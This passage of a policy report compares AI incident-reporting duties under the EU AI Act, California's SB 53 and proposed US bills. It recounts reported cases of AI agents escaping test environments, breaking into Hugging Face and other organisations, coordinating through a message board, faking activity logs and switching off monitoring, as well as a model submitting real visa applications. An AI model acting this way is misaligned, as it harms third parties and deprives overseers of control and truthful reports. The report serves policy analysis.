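These are the latest permitted dates, and Article 73 requires a report sooner if the provider has already established a likely link between its system and the incident. Article 73's deadlines run from the day the provider learns of the incident, while the Code's run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be much later.

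The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but a breach is not one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers but does little damage, the Code has a deadline for reporting it, even though the event may not be a serious incident under the Act. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority in any conflict.

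Both routes allow a company to report before it knows everything. Under Article 73, it can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. Under the Code, a company updates its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

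Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must tell the authorities before it investigates an incident in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Such a rule would matter a great deal for chatbots. OpenAI, for example, began changing ChatGPT on the day it recognised the flattery problem. The rule covers investigations, and it isn't clear that it would also cover an urgent repair like this one. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Code's commitment on incidents has no equivalent. The Code's signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years, but they can change the model before anyone else has examined it.

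### What the report contains

On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a template for reports under Article 55. Its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Code requires seven items in the first report:

- the start and end dates, or the best estimates
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to the incident
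- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's role
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safety measures that failed. They also include related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. If the company doesn't have some of this information, it has to record the gap.

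This is a better record than most in the earlier cases. Unlike the OECD's form, the Code requires reports to state the action taken and the model's version (it defines "model" to mean the relevant version). A full account of the inputs should also include the system prompt, although the Code doesn't list it separately in this section. If OpenAI had written such a report on its flattering update, it would have had to describe the people affected, which it did not do in its public postmortem. But the duty would have applied only if the update had caused serious harm.

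### A death after conversations with a chatbot

Suppose a man in France dies by suicide after months of conversations with a popular chatbot. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably wouldn't apply even after the postponement ends. Article 55 would apply if the chatbot's model is among the most capable. Death is a listed harm, so the company would mainly have to decide whether the model led to it.

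The company first has to find out about the death. Under the Code, signatories look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also help users and other companies report problems to them. A news article about the man could start the ten-day period if it gives the company reason to believe that its chatbot was involved. Even without proof, the company must report the death if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model helped to cause it.

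How likely this is depends on the conversations. If the chatbot encouraged the man to kill himself on the night he died, the company would find it hard to deny a link. If it persuaded him weeks earlier not to confide in his sister, the link would be indirect, and he might not have taken her advice anyway. If it only agreed with his gloomy view of his job, it may have made no difference. The words "directly or indirectly" clearly cover more than the first case, but they don't specify how much influence is enough.

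In the Raine case, the parents and OpenAI have read the same chat history but disagree about whether ChatGPT caused the death. A company that sincerely took OpenAI's view of a similar death in Europe might decide it had nothing to report. The authorities could then question that decision only if they learned about the case from someone else.

The Commission has tried to make companies less reluctant to report incidents. In its account of the template, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one objection, but not the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes.

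### A wrong answer that costs money

Causation is easier to show for the woman whose chatbot gave her the wrong tax deadline. She has the chatbot's answer, the correct date and a letter fining her, say, €300. Unless she had another reason to file late, the wrong answer led to the fine.

The harm in this case probably doesn't qualify. The Act requires serious harm to property and, unlike the OECD, doesn't specify whether lost money counts. Even if it does, a €300 loss is unlikely to be serious.

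If the chatbot gave the same answer to 10,000 people who each paid €300, they would lose €3 million between them. It isn't obvious whether a company should add these losses together or judge each one separately. The Code lets a company cover several similar serious incidents in one report, but each must already count as serious on its own. On a strict reading, a chatbot could cost its users millions of euros without its maker having to report it. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified the difficulty of applying the threshold for a serious incident uniformly as a key weakness of the rules.

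Financial firms already have to report major computer failures under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they would also report an incident under the AI Act only if it involved fundamental rights. A bank would report under the AI Act if its AI system refused people loans because of their ethnicity, but if a technical fault in the system lost customers' money, any report would go to financial regulators. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes a similar arrangement for critical infrastructure. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but no single collection of reports will cover all serious AI failures.

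### The reports filed so far

At least one company has filed a serious incident report. On September 7, 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's AI agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the event met the legal definition, since the wiki was dormant, nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. He suspects that OpenAI reported it anyway because it had just promised to disclose more and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

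The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under. The agents had been active on the wiki since the spring, and Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether the authorities also had to wait for the report.

In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another episode that month, known as the RubyGems incident after a public library of software. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have had a good reason for treating the two cases differently, but there isn't enough public information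 to judge.

OpenAI also disclosed to the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this breach but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

No authority appears to have published any of these reports, or even a summary, and the rules don't require them to. A report on a high-risk system goes from the provider to the national authority and then to the Commission. If it concerns fundamental rights, the bodies that protect those rights are also informed. The EU can share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

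The public might still learn something about an incident indirectly. Signatories write a Model Report on the risks of each major model, and a serious incident can be a reason to update it. They have promised to publish summaries of these reports and updates where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A careful reader could notice a new safeguard in a summary and guess that an incident had prompted it. Such a guess is far less useful to another developer than the root cause analysis, which stays with the company and the authorities.

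### Enforcement and the research exemption

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, get access to them and order recalls. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

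Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed on August 29 that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission has not published a full list. Virkkunen later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies test models in environments that the models can't break out of.

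That question followed a series of escapes. Besides the Hugging Face breach, an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

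On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of December 6, the Commission had not announced an investigation of either company.

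The companies may be able to argue that the law doesn't cover these tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. As Huxiu explains, the Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market, which a company does only when it first offers the model for distribution or use in the EU. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties in this part of the Act, including incident reporting, don't begin until release.

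This is a serious argument, but it may not fully protect OpenAI. Its agents ran on two models, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Signatories of the Code have also promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing, although a voluntary code can't extend the law.

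The exemption makes sense for a model that stays in the laboratory, because its failures harm nobody outside. It is much harder to defend when the model attacks another company's computers. If the exemption covers such attacks, the EU will have no right to a report on some of the most informative failures, and may have to change the law to get one.

### Whether to include near misses

A wider duty would avoid some of these arguments about harm. If companies had to report near misses, OpenAI would not have needed to decide whether a dormant wiki had been seriously damaged. Arnold and Llerena, writing about similar limits in US state laws, argue that reports should concern whatever would most change people's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. When an AI system has caused mass harm, the government will know about it anyway. They also think the duty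 to report should not wait until a company has established exactly what happened, since finding out is the purpose of a report.

Hennis found three places where the Code requires signatories to take account of near misses, such as when they reconsider whether a model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must also mention near misses in a serious incident report if the two seem connected. But if no serious incident follows, the Code's reporting rules don't require them to send information about near misses to the AI Office.

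The strongest practical objection is the number of reports. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that language models gave roughly 4 million bad responses to Americans in crisis in 2025. Many of these could arguably have ended in a death, so this one kind of failure could produce up to 11,000 near misses a day in the United States alone. No small team of officials could read that many reports.

Chatzitheodorou writes in *Four clocks, one incident* that a single incident can now start four separate EU reporting deadlines, and warns that the authorities may check every later statement against the first filing. This gives companies good reason to write cautiously and reveal little. They might also look less hard for problems if they had to report each one they found. Arnold and Llerena worry that companies might skip risk assessments because the results would create a duty to report. They suggest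 setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

These objections are convincing against reporting every near miss individually, but much less so against regular summaries. A company could report every few months how often its chatbot had responded badly to people in crisis, and whether the rate was rising. It could report rare events separately, such as an agent escaping from a test, even if nobody was harmed. The AI Office would then receive few enough reports to read, and it would see trends that individual reports would not show.

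## California's reporting law and the Hugging Face breach

Many of the companies that must report serious incidents in the EU are based in California, which has its own reporting law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its first real test came that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. A state official later said that OpenAI had not been required to report the breach.

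### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but even smaller frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives four kinds:

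- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

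A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

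To meet opponents' concerns, legislators amended the bill to limit "certain categories" of incident to those that result in harm, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If loss of control was one of those categories, the earlier wording might well have covered what happened in July. Supporters had reason to compromise because Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

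New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have their own deadlines and start dates, but Arnold and Llerena point out that both define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does. Any gap in California's definition therefore exists in all three states.

### What the state receives

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day limit is the same as the EU's longest one, but the report itself can be much shorter. It needs only four items:

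- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A company could fit all the required information into one paragraph. It doesn't have to report the model version, the cause, the number of people affected or what it has done to prevent a repeat. If it learns more later, it "may" amend the report, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to keep updating theirs.

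Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review the others. A member of the public must explain why the event qualifies, which is hard without knowing, for example, whether a model deceived its developer.

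The public can't read any of these reports, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Normally every three months, large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

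From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, combined summary each year of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary does not cover events below the threshold for a critical safety incident, so the first one may leave out the Hugging Face breach, probably the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### The breach and how it became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them in the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they also compromised parts of the company's research systems, and adds that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. This was a failure of OpenAI's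 internal testing, and no customer was using the agents.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company announced the breach on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected the attack with OpenAI. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

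According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it realised that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that doesn't watch its agents closely may go a long time without facing a deadline.

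In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research added many details after examining the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. Around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

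OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore describe in some detail what the agents did, but could not say what OpenAI's staff knew or when.

Other incidents also came to light haphazardly. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models shortly after OpenAI did. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the takeover of the German wiki, which had happened about four months earlier. Bastians and Herbosch mention a June breach of an Australian government health portal that also became public only later. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and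 disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, not through mandatory reports.

### Testing the breach against the definition

Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against the four categories in July. The first three were easy to rule out because nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the three things that can make a risk catastrophic, so this type of behaviour would have qualified if the harm had been large enough.

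That left the fourth category, deception, which has three parts. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, but based on the facts then public, the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs that METR described a month later make deception considerably easier to argue.

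Second, the behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for the agents to deceive it or attack a real company.

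The third part is the hardest to satisfy. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena write that better hacking skills make a catastrophe more possible, but so do most improvements in AI, and that a break-in with little financial damage is far less serious than 50 deaths. One could reply that hundreds of agents escaped together and hid their tracks, which revealed a danger few people had taken seriously. The law doesn't specify how much the risk must increase, or compared with what, so a company that preferred not to report could defend that choice.

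The state took the narrow view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR had not yet published its findings, so he may have known less about the deception when he reached that conclusion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Outsiders can't check compliance because the reports are confidential.

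A closer match for the fourth category may have appeared in October. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, and OpenAI would have had to argue mainly about the level of risk. Any report it made to the state would be secret.

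### What the thresholds mean for ordinary failures

If an attack by 700 agents fell below the threshold, failures of ordinary products have almost no chance of reaching it. Suppose a chatbot gave four million people the wrong tax deadline and each paid a $300 fine. Their combined loss of $1.2 billion would exceed the amount in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the chatbot's maker would not have to report it, because wrong tax advice is not a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or an escape from human control.

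A death after months of conversations with a chatbot is a harder case. In the EU, a single death is reportable if the model directly or indirectly led to it, but in California it is reportable only if it results from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control. A chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's rules does not seem to be out of control, because the company could still change it or switch it off on its own servers, though a lawyer for the family might argue otherwise. The Raines live in California, and the complaint they filed there probably put far more about their son's conversations on record than SB 53 would have, had it been in force.

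Most of the other failures described so far involved no physical injury and no escape. Grok's antisemitic posts, the gaps in the Copilot audit log and the decline of Claude Code would fall well outside the definition. The definition is narrow because the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, and legislators could reasonably leave defective products to consumer law. But as a result, none of the three state laws gives companies a reason to record how an ordinary chatbot failed or what they did to repair it.

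### Calls for a stronger law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

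The proposed wording fits the Hugging Face breach closely, and the word "could" would extend it to failed attacks. It would exclude many other incidents, such as an agent damaging only OpenAI's own systems or crashing a hospital's computers without exposing any data. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security rules to stop models from getting around internal controls.

Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives. The company had opposed SB 1047, and it supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying, found its claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because many policymakers don't yet realise that a model can be dangerous before it is released.

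Newsom responded on September 18 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. One possible change was to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The agency also had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and independent auditors based inside the companies.

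While the agency was working, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. According to the report, companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies then check what they say. *Trust but Verify* advises California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to decide how officials should sort incoming reports.

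Checks on incident reporting are weak because the company decides whether an event fits the definition. If it decides that the event doesn't, Cal OES normally has nothing to check.

The recommendations came out on November 18. They would have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, "expand safety incident reporting" and allow officials to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement doesn't say how much wider the reporting duty would be. In early December Newsom said he was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). Only the legislature can change the definition, and it has not yet done so.

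### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The heading of his complaint cites California's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of endangering people by testing models it knew to be dangerous. He wants court orders to change how the company operates, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

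OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach and would keep working with Bonta's office.

According to the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third. The complaint partly answers, for one company, a question KQED raised in July about how often models in development had gone wrong at companies that chose not to mention it. KQED noted then that nobody in government could answer.

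The opening pages of the complaint don't divide the 80 incidents by severity, and a "loss of control" could be an attack on another company or a brief, harmless attempt to reach a forbidden website. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about and sent mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI describes its efforts as "extensive and transparent", and the court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

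The case may also make companies more cautious about what they disclose. OpenAI gave investigators an unpublished figure, and the state used it in a lawsuit against the company. As McGregor warned, a frank record of failures can become evidence against whoever wrote it. OpenAI was responding to an official investigation and had less choice than a company making a voluntary report, but its competitors' lawyers have probably still taken note. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

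### How wide the duty should be

A common argument for narrow thresholds is that reporting is a burden, especially for small companies. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals would require more staff, technology and internal committees, and could protect established companies from new competitors. OpenAI itself says that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

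These costs come mostly from monitoring and securing the models. Writing down four items about an incident the company has already found takes very little work, so the burden is a poor reason to keep the reporting threshold so high. Arnold and Llerena suggest short reports for a wide range of events and more demanding ones for the narrow categories in today's laws. In urgent cases, a company could send a simple notice at once and a full account after it has dealt with the problem.

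Clarity is a better argument, because a company can tell whether somebody has died but may not be able to tell whether an agent that ignored an instruction was "out of control" or merely made a mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 but four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers. A vague reporting duty would leave honest companies unsure what to do and give others an excuse to say nothing.

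The present definition isn't very clear either, since lawyers and journalists read its fourth category differently. Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, a loss of control or an act of deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be required. They also want regulators to be able to refine the rules as they learn more. A list of concrete events would also help, because it is much easier to establish whether an agent entered another organisation's computers without permission than whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe.

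The third worry is that officials would receive too many reports. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all of an AI company's cybersecurity incidents. That is sensible, since the state would learn little about frontier AI from an employee's stolen laptop or a routine phishing email. But agent escapes seem rare enough to report one by one. A small office could handle OpenAI's 80 or so, even if several other companies had as many.

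A milder incident at Anthropic shows why the harm threshold matters. In October the company disclosed that a model had been practising on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Nobody was harmed, but other developers who test agents on copies of real websites would want to know that this can happen.

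The table compares how different definitions would apply to five events. All the answers except the state's view of the Hugging Face breach are interpretations of the definitions' wording.

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposed definition | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Agents compromise only OpenAI's own research systems | Arguable, if they deceived OpenAI | Probably not, because there is no third party | Yes |
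| A model files 20 real visa applications by mistake | No | Probably not, because it bypassed no security | Probably, because it was unexpected |
| A chatbot encourages one user's suicide | Probably not | No | Possibly, if a safeguard failed |
| A chatbot gives thousands of people the wrong tax deadline | No | No | Probably not |

Even with a wider threshold, reports this short would not be enough. Arnold and Llerena note that in the Hugging Face case, the four required items could leave open how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether similar incidents had happened before, and when OpenAI would restart the tests. GovAI adds that the law should specify which data companies must preserve, require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, and require checks that companies make the repairs they promise. GovAI also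 proposes that investigators share their lessons with other developers, who don't get them from confidential reports to Cal OES.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Changing the threshold would reduce that freedom only for the developers of the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's rules, and others like them, miss a growing danger from smaller models that anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer may never learn that anything went wrong, so Matias and Zhang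 want incident reporting that doesn't depend on the developer.

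## Proposals for a US national reporting system and the evidence from other industries

No general federal law requires AI companies to tell the US government when their models fail. In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives drafted two bills to address this. One would let people voluntarily submit information about flaws to a national database. The other would require developers of the most powerful models to report dangerous behaviour to the Commerce Department within a week, and the public would not see the reports.

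### Two House bills

The voluntary bill is H.R. 9333. Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina offered a replacement for its whole text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The replacement would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, run a programme to collect and track AI flaws. NIST would build a national database or adapt an existing one, and could ask a university or research institution to maintain it.

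Under the bill, a flaw need not involve malice or harm. The gap in Microsoft's Copilot audit log would count. A chatbot's repeated errors about a tax deadline probably would too, because the definition includes "other undesirable effects" of using an AI system. Neither the EU's reporting rules nor California's are that broad.

Reporting under the bill would be voluntary, and the bill sets no date for opening the database. It doesn't promise confidentiality to people who report, or protect them if their reports are later used in a lawsuit. For incidents, as opposed to flaws, NIST would only gather interested groups to consider a process and judge whether voluntary tracking was worth the cost. It would have three years to report to Congress, by which time vendors would probably have retired many of the models on sale when the law passed.

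H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these had occurred:

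- behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to copy them out
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important computer systems or build weapons of mass destruction
- an ability to speed up AI research greatly without being prompted, if this could have serious implications for security
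- a near miss, in which one of these was likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider prevented it

The department could add other triggers. An incident can qualify without anyone being hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified if the department had designated OpenAI's models. The bill excludes behaviour in tests only if it came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do once deployed. That exclusion would be hard to apply to a break-in at a real company.

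The capability triggers are less well designed. A model's hacking ability is ongoing, unlike a break-in, which happens on a particular date, and the bill does not specify whether one report per model is enough.

A report would describe what happened, when the developer discovered it, and any known causes, failed safeguards and risks to security or safety. It would not have to include the start date, the exact version or the number of people affected, though the department could ask for them. Developers would describe their repairs in later reports.

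In return, the bill would exempt the reports from freedom of information laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local authority could use its contents to regulate or punish that company, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty. These protections would not cover the underlying facts if someone obtained them independently. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each further day counting as a separate offence.

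Congressional leaders would hear of an imminent or continuing danger within 48 hours, and of other reports within 30 days. The bill lets agencies share reports with one another but has no equivalent of California's anonymised annual summary, so other developers might hear nothing.

### Senator Warner's bill and a three-channel proposal

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a voluntary reporting system like the one in H.R. 9333, but for incidents as well as flaws. Within a year, NIST would have to let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers report confirmed or suspected incidents, and open a public database of them. It would give all reports of the same event a single number and identify causes, including how people had deployed or misused the system. An event would count as a safety incident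 if it "materially increases" the risk to life, health, property or the environment, even if it harmed no one.

Warner's bill would keep submissions confidential and require NIST to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. It isn't clear how much of a confidential submission could appear in the public entry. The bill is also stricter before release than after it. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day, but they wouldn't have to report anything that went wrong afterwards.

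| | H.R. 9333 (Ross's text) | H.R. 9477 | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A flaw, with or without harm | A listed behaviour, capability, theft or near miss | A suspected or confirmed safety or security incident |
| Who reports | Volunteers | Designated developers, within 7 days | Volunteers |
| Recipient | NIST or a research body it chooses | Secretary of Commerce | NIST |
| What the public sees | Undecided | Nothing | A database that hides the identity of those affected |
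| Protection from lawsuits | None | Reports barred as evidence | No bar on use as evidence, but legal privilege survives |
| Penalty for silence | None | Up to $2 million a day | None |

None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The published texts of H.R. 9477 and Warner's bill are the introduced versions, and Ross's text is on the House Science Committee's website as an amendment.

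In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's CSET argued that the US needs three kinds of reports: mandatory reports from organisations about specified incidents, voluntary reports from people with no duty to file them, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Government, industry and non-profits would use one standard so that officials could combine their reports.

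Because this is a policy paper and not a bill, legislators would have to decide which reports to publish and which to keep out of court. H.R. 9477 would supply the mandatory channel, the other two bills would supply a voluntary one, and the AI Incident Database has taken citizen reports since 2020, but these separate channels have no common standard. Without one, a wrong answer, a lawsuit about it and the vendor's own report could end up in three collections with nothing to connect them.

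*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) uses a different trigger for reporting, which avoids much of the argument about harm. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would explain why it believed the system did not threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakened one of those claims, within 24 hours of discovering it. If a developer had claimed that its model would refuse to help with hacking, it would have to report a reliable way around the refusal even if no criminal had used it. But a developer could make vague claims, and so have less to report, unless officials insisted on precise ones.

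### Anthropic's disclosure and the White House's demand

The executive branch acted before Congress did. In early October 2026, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI.

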